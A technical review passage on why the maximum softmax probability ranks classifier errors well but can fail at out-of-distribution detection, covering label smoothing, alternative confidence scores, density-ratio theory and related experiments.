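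In theory, label smoothing need not affect the ranking. The expected loss at $x$ is lowest when the network outputs $(1-\alpha)\eta_k(x)+\alpha/K$ for each class $k$. The MSP is then $(1-\alpha)\max_k\eta_k(x)+\alpha/K$, which ranks inputs in the same order as their largest true class probability. The harm to the ranking must therefore come from inputs that the network does not fit this well.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, explain it through the effect of the loss on the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the network's probability for that class minus the target. Averaged over the possible true labels, smoothing therefore adds

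$$\alpha\left(\eta_{\hat y}(x)-\frac1K\right)$$

to the gradient for the predicted class. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a positive value pushes it down. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the added push is 0.095 if the label is right with probability 0.95, but only 0.030 if it is right with probability 0.3. Smoothing thus lowers the top logit most on the inputs where the network deserves to be confident, which brings their scores closer to those of the errors.

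Xia and colleagues tested this by training networks that differed only in the strength of label smoothing. They used two network designs on ImageNet and a third that labels every pixel of street scenes. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. To reach a 1% error rate on ImageNet, every smoothed network had to reject nearly all the images. In one street scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed network was highly confident in this mistake.

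Normalising the logits largely removed the damage from label smoothing. Xia and colleagues explain that normalisation lowers confidence more when the largest logit is high, which compensates for the uneven push during training. They also found that many networks that ranked their errors badly in earlier comparisons had used label smoothing. Those networks differ in other ways too, so Xia and colleagues' own experiments are stronger evidence. Cattelan and Silva suspect that mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, has a similar effect to label smoothing.

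### The sum of squared probabilities

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, in *DOCTOR*, argue that the MSP discards useful information because it ignores every softmax output except the largest. Their score uses the sum of the squares of all the outputs, $\hat g(x)=\sum_k\hat p_k(x)^2$.

They support it with bounds on the error probability of the network's label. If the outputs are the true probabilities, the bounds reduce to

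$$1-\sqrt{\hat g(x)} \;\le\; 1-\max_k\hat p_k(x) \;\le\; 1-\hat g(x).$$

For the hazy vehicle with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), $\hat g$ is 0.54, which bounds the error probability between 0.27 and 0.46. But when the outputs are accurate, the largest probability already gives the exact error probability, 1 − 0.7 = 0.30, so the bounds give no reason to prefer $\hat g$. Inaccurate outputs widen the bounds by an amount that depends on the distance between the estimated and true probabilities.

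Granese and colleagues tested the sum of squares on seven datasets. Its AUROC was at most 0.2 percentage points above the MSP's on images and 0.7 to 2.3 points above it on text. These differences are unreliable, because they also report different AUROCs for two scores that must rank inputs identically. On CIFAR-10, they report 68.5% for $(1-\text{MSP})/\text{MSP}$ and 93.8% for the MSP. On all three text datasets, $(1-\text{MSP})/\text{MSP}$ did as well as the sum of squares. One of these datasets, IMDB reviews, has only two classes, so the sum of squares must also rank its inputs as the MSP does. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the discrepancies arose because the ROC curves were calculated at too few thresholds.

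The sum of squares showed no advantage over the MSP in later comparisons. It did slightly worse on both networks in Cattelan and Silva's table, and its average improvement across 84 networks was zero.

A second version of DOCTOR uses the gradient of the score to alter each image slightly before scoring it. Its AUROC on the four image datasets was 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than the MSP's. However, Granese and colleagues chose settings that worked well on average across the datasets they tested, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

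### Learning to recognise errors

The second network in ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, predicts the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This is low when the classifier is confidently wrong, even though the MSP is high. If the second network minimises squared error, its best output at $x$ is the average

$$\sum_k \eta_k(x)\,\hat p_k(x).$$

Suppose the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) for an image whose true class probabilities are (0.1, 0.9, 0). Its MSP is 0.9, but the average probability it assigns to the true class is only 0.18, so a second network that predicted this average perfectly would reveal the mistake. If the classifier's outputs are exact, the average equals the sum of their squares, which does not always give the best ranking when the goal is to count errors.

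In practice, a second network has to learn from the classifier's mistakes, and a large classifier makes few mistakes on its training data. This may be why ConfidNet was inconsistent in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues.

In a related test, Rabanser and Papernot used a held-out fifth of the training data to train a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. During training, the small network gained almost no advantage over 1−MSP on CIFAR-10, a clear one on CIFAR-100, and a larger one on the car photographs. The MSP therefore seems to miss more information on the harder datasets. However, the test measured squared error, so part of the advantage could come from better calibration instead of a better ranking.

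SelectiveNet trains the classifier together with an acceptance score that determines whether each input is accepted. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, point out that this score is trained on the training loss, which is close to zero for almost every image once the network has memorised its training data. They add a penalty for the squared difference between the acceptance score and the MSP, and report better results than SelectiveNet and DeepGamblers on three image datasets.

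The MSP may be the better score even for networks with such an output. Feng and colleagues (2023), cited by both Mishra and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva, trained networks with several of these methods, then discarded the special output and ranked inputs by the MSP. The MSP ranked them better than the special output did, which suggests that the benefit came from how the training changed the classifier.

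*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu et al., 2022) found that label smoothing and mixup harm error detection. It instead proposes training toward a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. This adds no output to the model, and the paper reports that it separates errors from correct predictions better.

### Ensembles and distances between features

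An ensemble can change the ranking because its members often disagree on inputs that a single network labels confidently. Averaging their outputs lowers the MSP on those inputs and leaves it high where they agree. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, an ensemble of five reduced the area of the gap by 16% to 24%, the largest reduction in the table. Part of that reduction may come from higher accuracy rather than a better ranking, since Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembles made fewer errors on medical images but didn't consistently separate errors from correct predictions better. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as a single network.

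Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, add information from a single network's internal features. They point out that, to a first approximation, small changes to the features at any input affect the MSP along only one direction, so a vision transformer with 768 features has 767 directions that don't affect it. The same is true of any smooth score, including the true error probability, so this is not in itself a defect. Whether those 767 directions contain useful information has to be tested.

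Their method, CANARY, looks for it in four steps:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the network labels correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. Shin and Kim expect these directions to contain mainly the differences between classes, which the MSP already reflects.
2. For a new image, measure the distance between what remains of its features and those of the training images in its predicted class, using the 100th nearest.
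3. Convert this distance and the MSP to percentiles among correctly labelled validation images, so that they are on the same scale.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on corrupted ImageNet images, artistic renditions and natural photographs selected to be difficult. The table gives averages over 77 test conditions for three networks. The excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking.

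| Network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 85.5% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 85.8% | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 84.1% | 0.088 | 0.078 |

The improvements are small but consistent. Across five networks, CANARY had an excess AURC at least as good as the MSP's in 382 of 385 conditions, and the three losses were negligible. It helped most on natural changes in the images and on networks whose MSP ranked errors badly. For example, it raised the AUROC of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, by 0.42 points for the version with the weaker MSP and by 0.08 points for the other.

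CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features look typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim compared it with 19 other scores, but not with the logit gap or Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits, which take less computation and gave large improvements on many networks with a weak MSP. Shin and Kim's experiments therefore do not measure how much CANARY's distances would add to a score that already corrects the logits.

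## Why the argument does not cover out-of-distribution inputs

If a network's outputs equal the true class probabilities at an input, 1−MSP is the lowest error probability any classifier can have there. This result assumes that the input has class probabilities, that they sum to one over the network's $K$ classes, and that the aim is to avoid wrong labels. These assumptions can all fail for OOD inputs, and better calibration on ordinary data does not restore them.

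### Training leaves some outputs undetermined

Write $\pi_k$ for the share of training inputs that belong to class $k$, $p_k(x)$ for the density of inputs from that class, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for the density of all training inputs. Bayes' rule gives the class posterior as

$$\eta_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p_k(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

Where no training input can occur, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the posterior is undefined. Training does not constrain the network there either. Its expected cross-entropy is

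$$\int p_{\text{in}}(x)\Big[-\sum_k \eta_k(x)\log \hat p_k(x)\Big]dx ,$$

which stays the same however the outputs change in a region where $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero. Those outputs depend instead on the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. In practice, the same is true where $p_{\text{in}}$ is positive but so low that no training example falls nearby.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained one CIFAR-10 network in the usual way and another that also learned to give every class the same probability on noise images. Both mislabelled 8.87% of the test set, and their average MSPs on the test set were 94.9% and 94.6%. On new noise images, the average MSP was 82.5% for the first network and 10.0% for the second. Their test results were too similar to predict this difference.

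Covariate shift causes a milder problem, because each input still has a correct label. But the mix of inputs can differ from the one on which the network was calibrated. In the earlier example, two groups have an MSP of 0.8 but accuracies of 95% and 65%, so the average accuracy matches the MSP only when both groups are equally common. If every new photograph comes from the second group, the MSP is still 0.8 but the accuracy is 65%.

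### For a new class, every label is wrong

When a network trained to classify only cars, trucks and buses is given an image of a bicycle, every label has a conditional risk of 1, but 1−MSP can be at most 2/3. If the network labels the bicycle "car" with an MSP of 0.98, then 1−MSP is 0.02 while the conditional risk is 1.

Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2 would accept this label, and with a cost above 2/3 it would accept every bicycle.

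### The best test compares two densities

An OOD detector has to decide which of two sources an input came from. Let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the density of the OOD inputs. The best detector flags an input when the density ratio is above a threshold:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \tau .$$

Flagging a small region around $x$ catches OOD inputs in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and raises false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{in}}(x)$. To catch the most OOD inputs with a limited number of false alarms, a detector should therefore flag the regions with the highest ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ first. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma again, applied to the source of the input rather than to whether the predicted label is correct. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this optimal score does not depend on the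 loss for the prediction task.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking by the density ratio is equivalent to ranking by the probability that an input is OOD. If $r$ is the ratio and a share $w$ of all inputs are OOD, this probability is

$$\frac{w\,r}{w\,r+1-w},$$

which rises with $r$ for any $w$ between 0 and 1. A designer can therefore rank inputs without knowing how common OOD inputs will be, but still has to know or assume what they look like.

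The class probabilities do not determine this ratio. The training distribution is the product of $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $\eta_y(x)$, and $p_{\text{in}}$ can change while every class probability stays the same. The OOD density does not appear in the product. Two tasks with identical class probabilities can therefore require opposite rankings for OOD detection.

Knowing $p_{\text{in}}$ alone is not enough either. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that flagging the inputs of lowest density is optimal for detecting uniform noise, which may look nothing like the OOD inputs a system receives. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which the training inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the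 training density is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the best detector flags the largest numbers and has an AUROC of 92.1%. Flagging the numbers of lowest training density means flagging both tails, which lowers the AUROC to 85.5%.

### Exact class probabilities can give the wrong ranking

A classifier with perfect probabilities can fail completely at OOD detection. Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes, with normal distributions centred on −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of the class centred on +1 is

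$$\eta_+(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}} .$$

| Input $x$ | Density of training inputs | MSP with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| 10 | about $5\times10^{-19}$ | about $1-2\times10^{-9}$ |

The MSP is lowest at 0, where training inputs are common, and almost exactly one at 10, where there are practically none. This ranking is optimal for detecting errors. Any label at 0 is wrong half the time, while an input at 10 is about 485 million times as likely to have come from the class centred on +1 as from the other class, assuming that it came from one of the two.

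Now suppose the OOD inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 10, also with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of them have a higher MSP than nearly all ordinary inputs, so the AUROC of 1−MSP is essentially zero. If the same classifier instead receives OOD inputs clustered around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC is about 96%.

More training data would not help, because it would only bring a network's outputs closer to the exact probabilities. Flagging high MSPs instead of low ones would detect the inputs near 10, but it would reject the labels most likely to be correct.

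### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein and colleagues prove that a large family of networks is almost always highly confident far from the training data. These networks alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

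The proof follows an input $x$ as its values are all multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$:

1. The regions are convex, so the scaled input cannot leave one and return to it later. Because there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one.
2. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change.
3. Unless two classes tie for the largest $v_k\!\cdot x$, the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows without limit, and the MSP approaches one.

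The result holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it. For three classes with $v_k\!\cdot x$ equal to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and constants of zero, the MSP is 0.40 at $\alpha=1$, 0.87 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=50$. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this rise but does not prevent it.

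Class probabilities can be correct even when they give high confidence far from the data. In the example with two normal distributions, the exact logit gap is $2x$, which also grows without limit. Hein and colleagues prove that the opposite happens in radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink to almost zero and every class gets almost the same probability. At $x=10$, such a network could output 0.5 where the exact probability is nearly one, and this low confidence would correctly mark the input as unfamiliar despite the large error in the class probability.

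The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until a network's MSP reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had an MSP above 95% on every ordinarily trained network. The experiment shows that these networks can also be highly confident on valid but meaningless images, which does not follow from the theorem.

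### What the softmax removes when a class is missing

In open-set classification, the system receives inputs from the known classes and from one or more classes absent from training. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that the MSP can give the wrong decisions in this setting, even though the new inputs come from the same kind of source as the old ones, which seems to favour the MSP.

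Let $u(x)$ be the probability that an input belongs to the unseen class, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that it belongs to known class $k$, so that $u$ and all the $q_k$ sum to one. Because the training data exclude the unseen class, a network with exact probabilities outputs

$$\eta_k(x) = \frac{q_k(x)}{1-u(x)} .$$

Dividing by $1-u(x)$ makes the outputs sum to one, which hides how probable the unseen class was. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs belong to that class, the density ratio is

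$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{u(x)}{1-u(x)} .$$

The ratio rises with $u(x)$, so the best detector rejects an input when $u(x)$ exceeds some cut-off $t$. Since the MSP is $\max_k q_k(x)/(1-u(x))$, this condition is equivalent to

$$\text{MSP}(x) > \frac{\max_k q_k(x)}{1-t} .$$

For a given $\max_k q_k$, the MSP is higher when the unseen class is more probable, because $\max_k q_k$ is divided by a smaller number. The optimal rule therefore rejects inputs whose MSP is *above* a threshold, while the usual rule rejects inputs whose MSP is below a threshold.

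Suppose a fifth of all inputs are bicycles, which were not in the network's training data, and the designer gives equal weight to the share of bicycles accepted and the share of other vehicles rejected. The cut-off $t$ is then 0.2. The table applies the rule to two unclear photographs.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car, truck, bus | 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 |
| Bicycle | 0.50 | 0.05 |
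| MSP | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Threshold in the optimal rule | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Optimal decision | reject | accept |
| Usual rule, rejecting MSPs below 0.7 | accept | reject |

The inequality does not imply that a high MSP generally indicates a new class. Its threshold differs for each input because it depends on $\max_k q_k(x)$, and neither $q_k$ nor $u$ can be recovered from the network's outputs. The inequality only restates $u(x)>t$, so it gives no usable rule for the MSP.

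Narasimhan and colleagues also give an example in which the MSP carries no information about the unseen class. If there are three known classes and they are equally probable at every input, the MSP is always 1/3, whether the probability of the unseen class, a bicycle, is 0.01 or 0.99. A threshold on the MSP therefore accepts every input or rejects every input. The printed example reverses the inequality for rejection by MSP, and its cut-off for $u(x)$ is right only if half of all inputs belong to the unseen class, but neither error affects the conclusion. The largest logit can fail in the same way, because it also lacks information about $p_{\text{out}}$.

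These results show that the MSP can fail, but they do not measure how often it does. That depends on how often inputs from new classes happen to get lower MSPs than inputs from familiar classes.

### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

Li and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. They distinguish uncertainty about which known class is correct (label uncertainty) from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution (OOD uncertainty). The MSP measures label uncertainty, and using it to detect OOD inputs assumes that the two rise together. This assumption fails when an in-distribution input is ambiguous or when the network labels an OOD input confidently.

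To test the first kind of failure, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Networks are less confident about these photographs, as they should be when more than one label is correct. The AUROC for separating them from photographs of classes outside ImageNet's thousand was only about 60%.

For the second kind, they trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and tested it on images of dogs. It confidently labelled many of them as trucks, and its MSPs for dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. A network can learn features that separate cars from trucks without learning any that separate trucks from dogs. Larger networks trained on ImageNet had a similar problem with images of striped textures, for which the AUROC was close to 50%.

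Li and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the failures, so the cases do not measure typical performance. A broader test covered 14 networks and three OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, the MSP also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average. Random scores would have accepted 95%, so the MSP did detect some of them. On the photographs of new classes, the MSP accepted 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and still accepted 56.2% with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

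They also tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same 95% threshold, it accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 82.6% of pairs from QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia articles. The SNLI result is no better than chance, but it may do little harm, since SNLI uses the same three labels and the model may classify many of its pairs correctly.

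Some remedies, such as measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters, do not answer the objection. This uncertainty disappears with unlimited training data, but OOD inputs can still occur. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that such a method became worse at OOD detection as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a network that does not model this uncertainty.

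Another remedy is to add an "unseen" class and train it on examples from outside the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more closely. The density ratio explains this result, because the extra examples stand in for $p_{\text{out}}$ and so help only to the extent that they resemble later out-of-distribution inputs.

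Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because the network learns a wider range of features. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for the MSP. The AUROC rose sharply for some networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but this larger dataset includes the classes treated as new in the test, so the networks had already seen them.

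### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Defenders of the MSP can reply that detecting novel inputs is the wrong goal. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 tests, using 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on in-distribution images. When the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, it missed a larger share and also rejected many altered images that the network had labelled correctly.

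They then compared six real detectors, including the MSP, and found that the detectors ranked differently for OOD detection than for catching errors. Shin and Kim also note that detectors designed for OOD inputs, such as those that measure distances between features, consistently do worse than the MSP at failure prediction. A low score on an OOD benchmark is therefore weak evidence against using the MSP to find errors.

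This reply works for covariate shift, where a system should accept unfamiliar inputs that it labels correctly, but not for new classes. Any label the system gives a bicycle is wrong, so a system that aims only to avoid errors must reject bicycles too, and the class probabilities do not guarantee that bicycles will have a low MSP. Such a system needs a rule that uses both the conditional risk and the density ratio.

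### Can a detector learn from ordinary data alone?

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, partly answer the more pessimistic claim that no method trained only on ordinary inputs can succeed. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that, without further assumptions, a detector cannot always learn to recognise OOD inputs, even if ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap and however many training examples it is given. Any finite sample is consistent with many training distributions, which leave different regions free for OOD inputs.

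Learning to detect OOD inputs becomes possible if they are always more than some known distance $\tau$ from ordinary inputs. A detector can then accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for non-overlapping distributions when either the ordinary or the OOD inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that existing methods may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

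These results support OOD detection in general, but not the MSP in particular. The detector that accepts inputs near training examples uses the positions of those examples but not their classes. In the example with two normal distributions, with $\tau = 1$, it would almost certainly reject an input at 10, where the MSP is nearly 1.

Some reported failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector whose AUROC on scanned documents was 32.6%, far below chance. The test treated memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of ordinary documents. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

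This detector measured how a network's internal features respond to disturbances, so the correction does not show that the MSP would improve. The correction also did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 corrected tests, a simple classifier with access to labelled OOD examples reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The features often contained the necessary information, but ordinary data was not enough to identify which part to use.

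### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Calibration guarantees that a network's confidence matches its accuracy on average over inputs drawn at random from the training distribution. An adversary who can choose the input needs only one that the network misclassifies with a high MSP. A perfectly calibrated network can still have many such inputs, because they are too rare in the training distribution to affect the average.

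The MSP had an AUROC of 82.7% for random noise images on Hein and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Its AUROC was only 3.5% for noise images chosen to produce high confidence, which means that these images nearly always had a higher MSP than real photographs.

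## Why the score still detects many out-of-distribution inputs

The MSP usually separates out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones much better than chance, although even exact class probabilities would not guarantee this. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that its AUROC is between 75% and 99% on common image tests, and that methods designed to measure unfamiliarity typically gain only 1 to 5 points over it. They attribute the MSP's performance to how the last layer spaces the classes and to which features reach that layer.

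### How the last layer spaces the classes

The last hidden layer of a network turns an input into a vector of features, $\phi(x)$. Leaving out the bias, which tends to be small, the logit for class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k\cdot\phi(x) = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\cos\theta_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector for the class and $\theta_k$ the angle between it and the features. The MSP is low near the boundaries between classes, so it flags an OOD input only if the input's features lie closer to a boundary than those of nearly all training inputs.

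Pearce and colleagues consider equally common classes whose average features have a fixed length. They prove that a regularised cross-entropy is then lowest when the classes' weight vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly. With three classes, the vectors point 120° apart. This spacing leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. Trained networks come close to this spacing, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, lie somewhat nearer each other.

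To test whether the spacing matters, they trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits and used photographs of clothing as OOD inputs. Some networks learned their final-layer weights, while others used weights fixed in advance. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. The AUROC was 98.6% with learned weights and 98.9% with evenly spaced fixed weights, but between 69.5% and 73.6% with three badly spaced arrangements. The bad arrangements also raised the cross-entropy, in one case from 0.01 to 0.36, so the networks were less confident about the digits too, which alone would make digits harder to tell from clothing.

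### What the earlier layers filter out

Good spacing between the classes helps only if unfamiliar inputs land between them. Pearce and colleagues argue that they often do, because training keeps the features that distinguish the known classes and discards the rest. An unfamiliar image tends to activate these features weakly, or in combinations that no training class produces.

Either effect can lower the MSP. With three weight vectors of length 1 spaced 120° apart, a feature vector of length 4 in the "car" direction gives logits of (4, −2, −2) and an MSP of 0.995. Shortening it to length 1 lowers the MSP to 0.69, much as a higher temperature would. Keeping the length at 4 but turning the vector halfway towards "truck" gives logits of (2, 2, −4) and an MSP of 0.50.

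Pearce and colleagues also use this argument to answer the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become confident far from the data. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, there is little to filter out, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example. Images, however, have far more structure and a bounded range of pixel values. To test the filtering directly, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but contained digit-like strokes. The filtering is therefore real but incomplete, since the network was confident about these patterns even though they are not digits.

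They also estimated how much each kind of failure lowers the AUROC. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. The AUROC averaged 87.7% for the MSP, 88.4% for the entropy and 92.6% for a density model fitted to the last layer's features. They attribute the 4.2-point gap between the entropy and the density model to unfamiliar inputs that fall in regions where the classifier is confident or are hard to tell from ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, up to 100%, to OOD inputs whose features coincide with those of training inputs, which no score computed from these features could detect. The 7.4 points are an upper estimate because they include any error in the density model.

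### The absence of familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis, a more specific version of the filtering account, holds that networks detect a new class mainly by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, a network that has learned to detect wheels, windscreens and headlights has no detector for handlebars, but a bicycle activates fewer of the network's existing features than a car does.

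Proponents of this explanation trained a network on eight classes of photographs and held out seven others. To identify the features that respond to the main object rather than its background, they blurred the object in familiar images and recorded which features weakened. Across 857 images of the new classes, the features that normally count in favour of a class accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit. In the image that the network found least familiar, the weakness of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3.

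If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new, and blurring the familiar objects did lower the AUROC from 67% to 54%. Extra training classes should also help, because they supply more features. With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, training on the other 80 as well raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%. Other explanations could also account for both results, since blurring is itself a shift and better features would help under almost any of them. The count of weakened features is stronger evidence, but it concerns the largest logit, which can fall without lowering the MSP.

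The hypothesis also implies that the score can miss an unfamiliar object that appears beside a familiar one. If a classifier was trained on cars but not bicycles, a photograph of a bicycle beside a parked car still contains all the familiar features of a car, so the score stays high and the bicycle goes undetected.

### Better classifiers and unseen classes

If unfamiliar inputs are detectable because they lack the features of the known classes, a network that learns those features better should also be better at detecting new classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes of a dataset and tested whether they could detect the rest. Across three methods and several small datasets, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the new ones had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this correlation reflects differences between the datasets, because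 both classification and detection are easier with digits than with photographs. Across network designs on ImageNet alone, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes close to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones.

They then improved the training with more passes over the data, stronger image augmentation and, on one dataset, label smoothing. The table gives the AUROC for detecting new classes.

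| Known and new classes | MSP, as earlier papers reported it | MSP, better training | Largest logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 and 180 | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

Training accounted for most of the improvement, and the change of score for much less. Many published gains over the MSP were therefore measured against a weak baseline. On TinyImageNet, the old figure came from networks trained for only 30 epochs.

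Vaze and colleagues suggest that training lengthens the feature vectors of easy examples and keeps those of hard examples short, and that inputs from new classes then resemble hard examples. They also offer a justification based on calibration, but it assumes what it needs to show, that low confidence indicates a new class.

Detection does not always improve with accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet, using 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by ordinary training (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The rise was steep for the MSP, but most of the less accurate networks had been trained to resist adversarial inputs, and such networks differ from ordinary ones in more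 than accuracy.

The decline is small, but it shows that training a more accurate classifier does not necessarily improve detection. Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to training methods such as mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These methods narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

### What other scores measure

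The main alternatives to the MSP use the same logits, or the features behind them. Higher values mean more familiar in each formula below.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ |
| Energy score | $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ |
| ODIN | $\text{MSP}_T(\tilde x)$, with $\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log \text{MSP}_T(x)\big)$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $-\min_k\,(\phi-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_k)$ |
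| Nearest neighbours | minus the distance from $\phi$ to its $m$-th nearest training example |

In ODIN, $T$ is a high temperature and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to the image. The Mahalanobis method fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, with mean $\mu_k$ for class $k$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a relative version that corrects the distance with a single normal distribution fitted without regard to class.

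Taking the logarithm of the softmax shows how the first two scores relate to the MSP:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The log of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, so a change that shifts both equally leaves the MSP the same. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give an MSP of 0.665, but the maximum logit rises from 2 to 12 and the energy score from 2.41 to 12.41. With $K$ classes, the energy score is always between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, so these two scores usually rank inputs similarly.

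Vaze and colleagues write that the softmax cancels the length of the feature vector. That is not quite right, since shortening the vector did lower the MSP in the example with three directions. What the softmax removes is a shift common to all classes. With evenly spaced weights and no biases, the logits always sum to zero and no such shift is possible. The scores can still disagree, because the MSP depends mostly on the closest competitor:

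| Logits (car, truck, bus) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, −9) | 0.73 | 5 | 5.31 |
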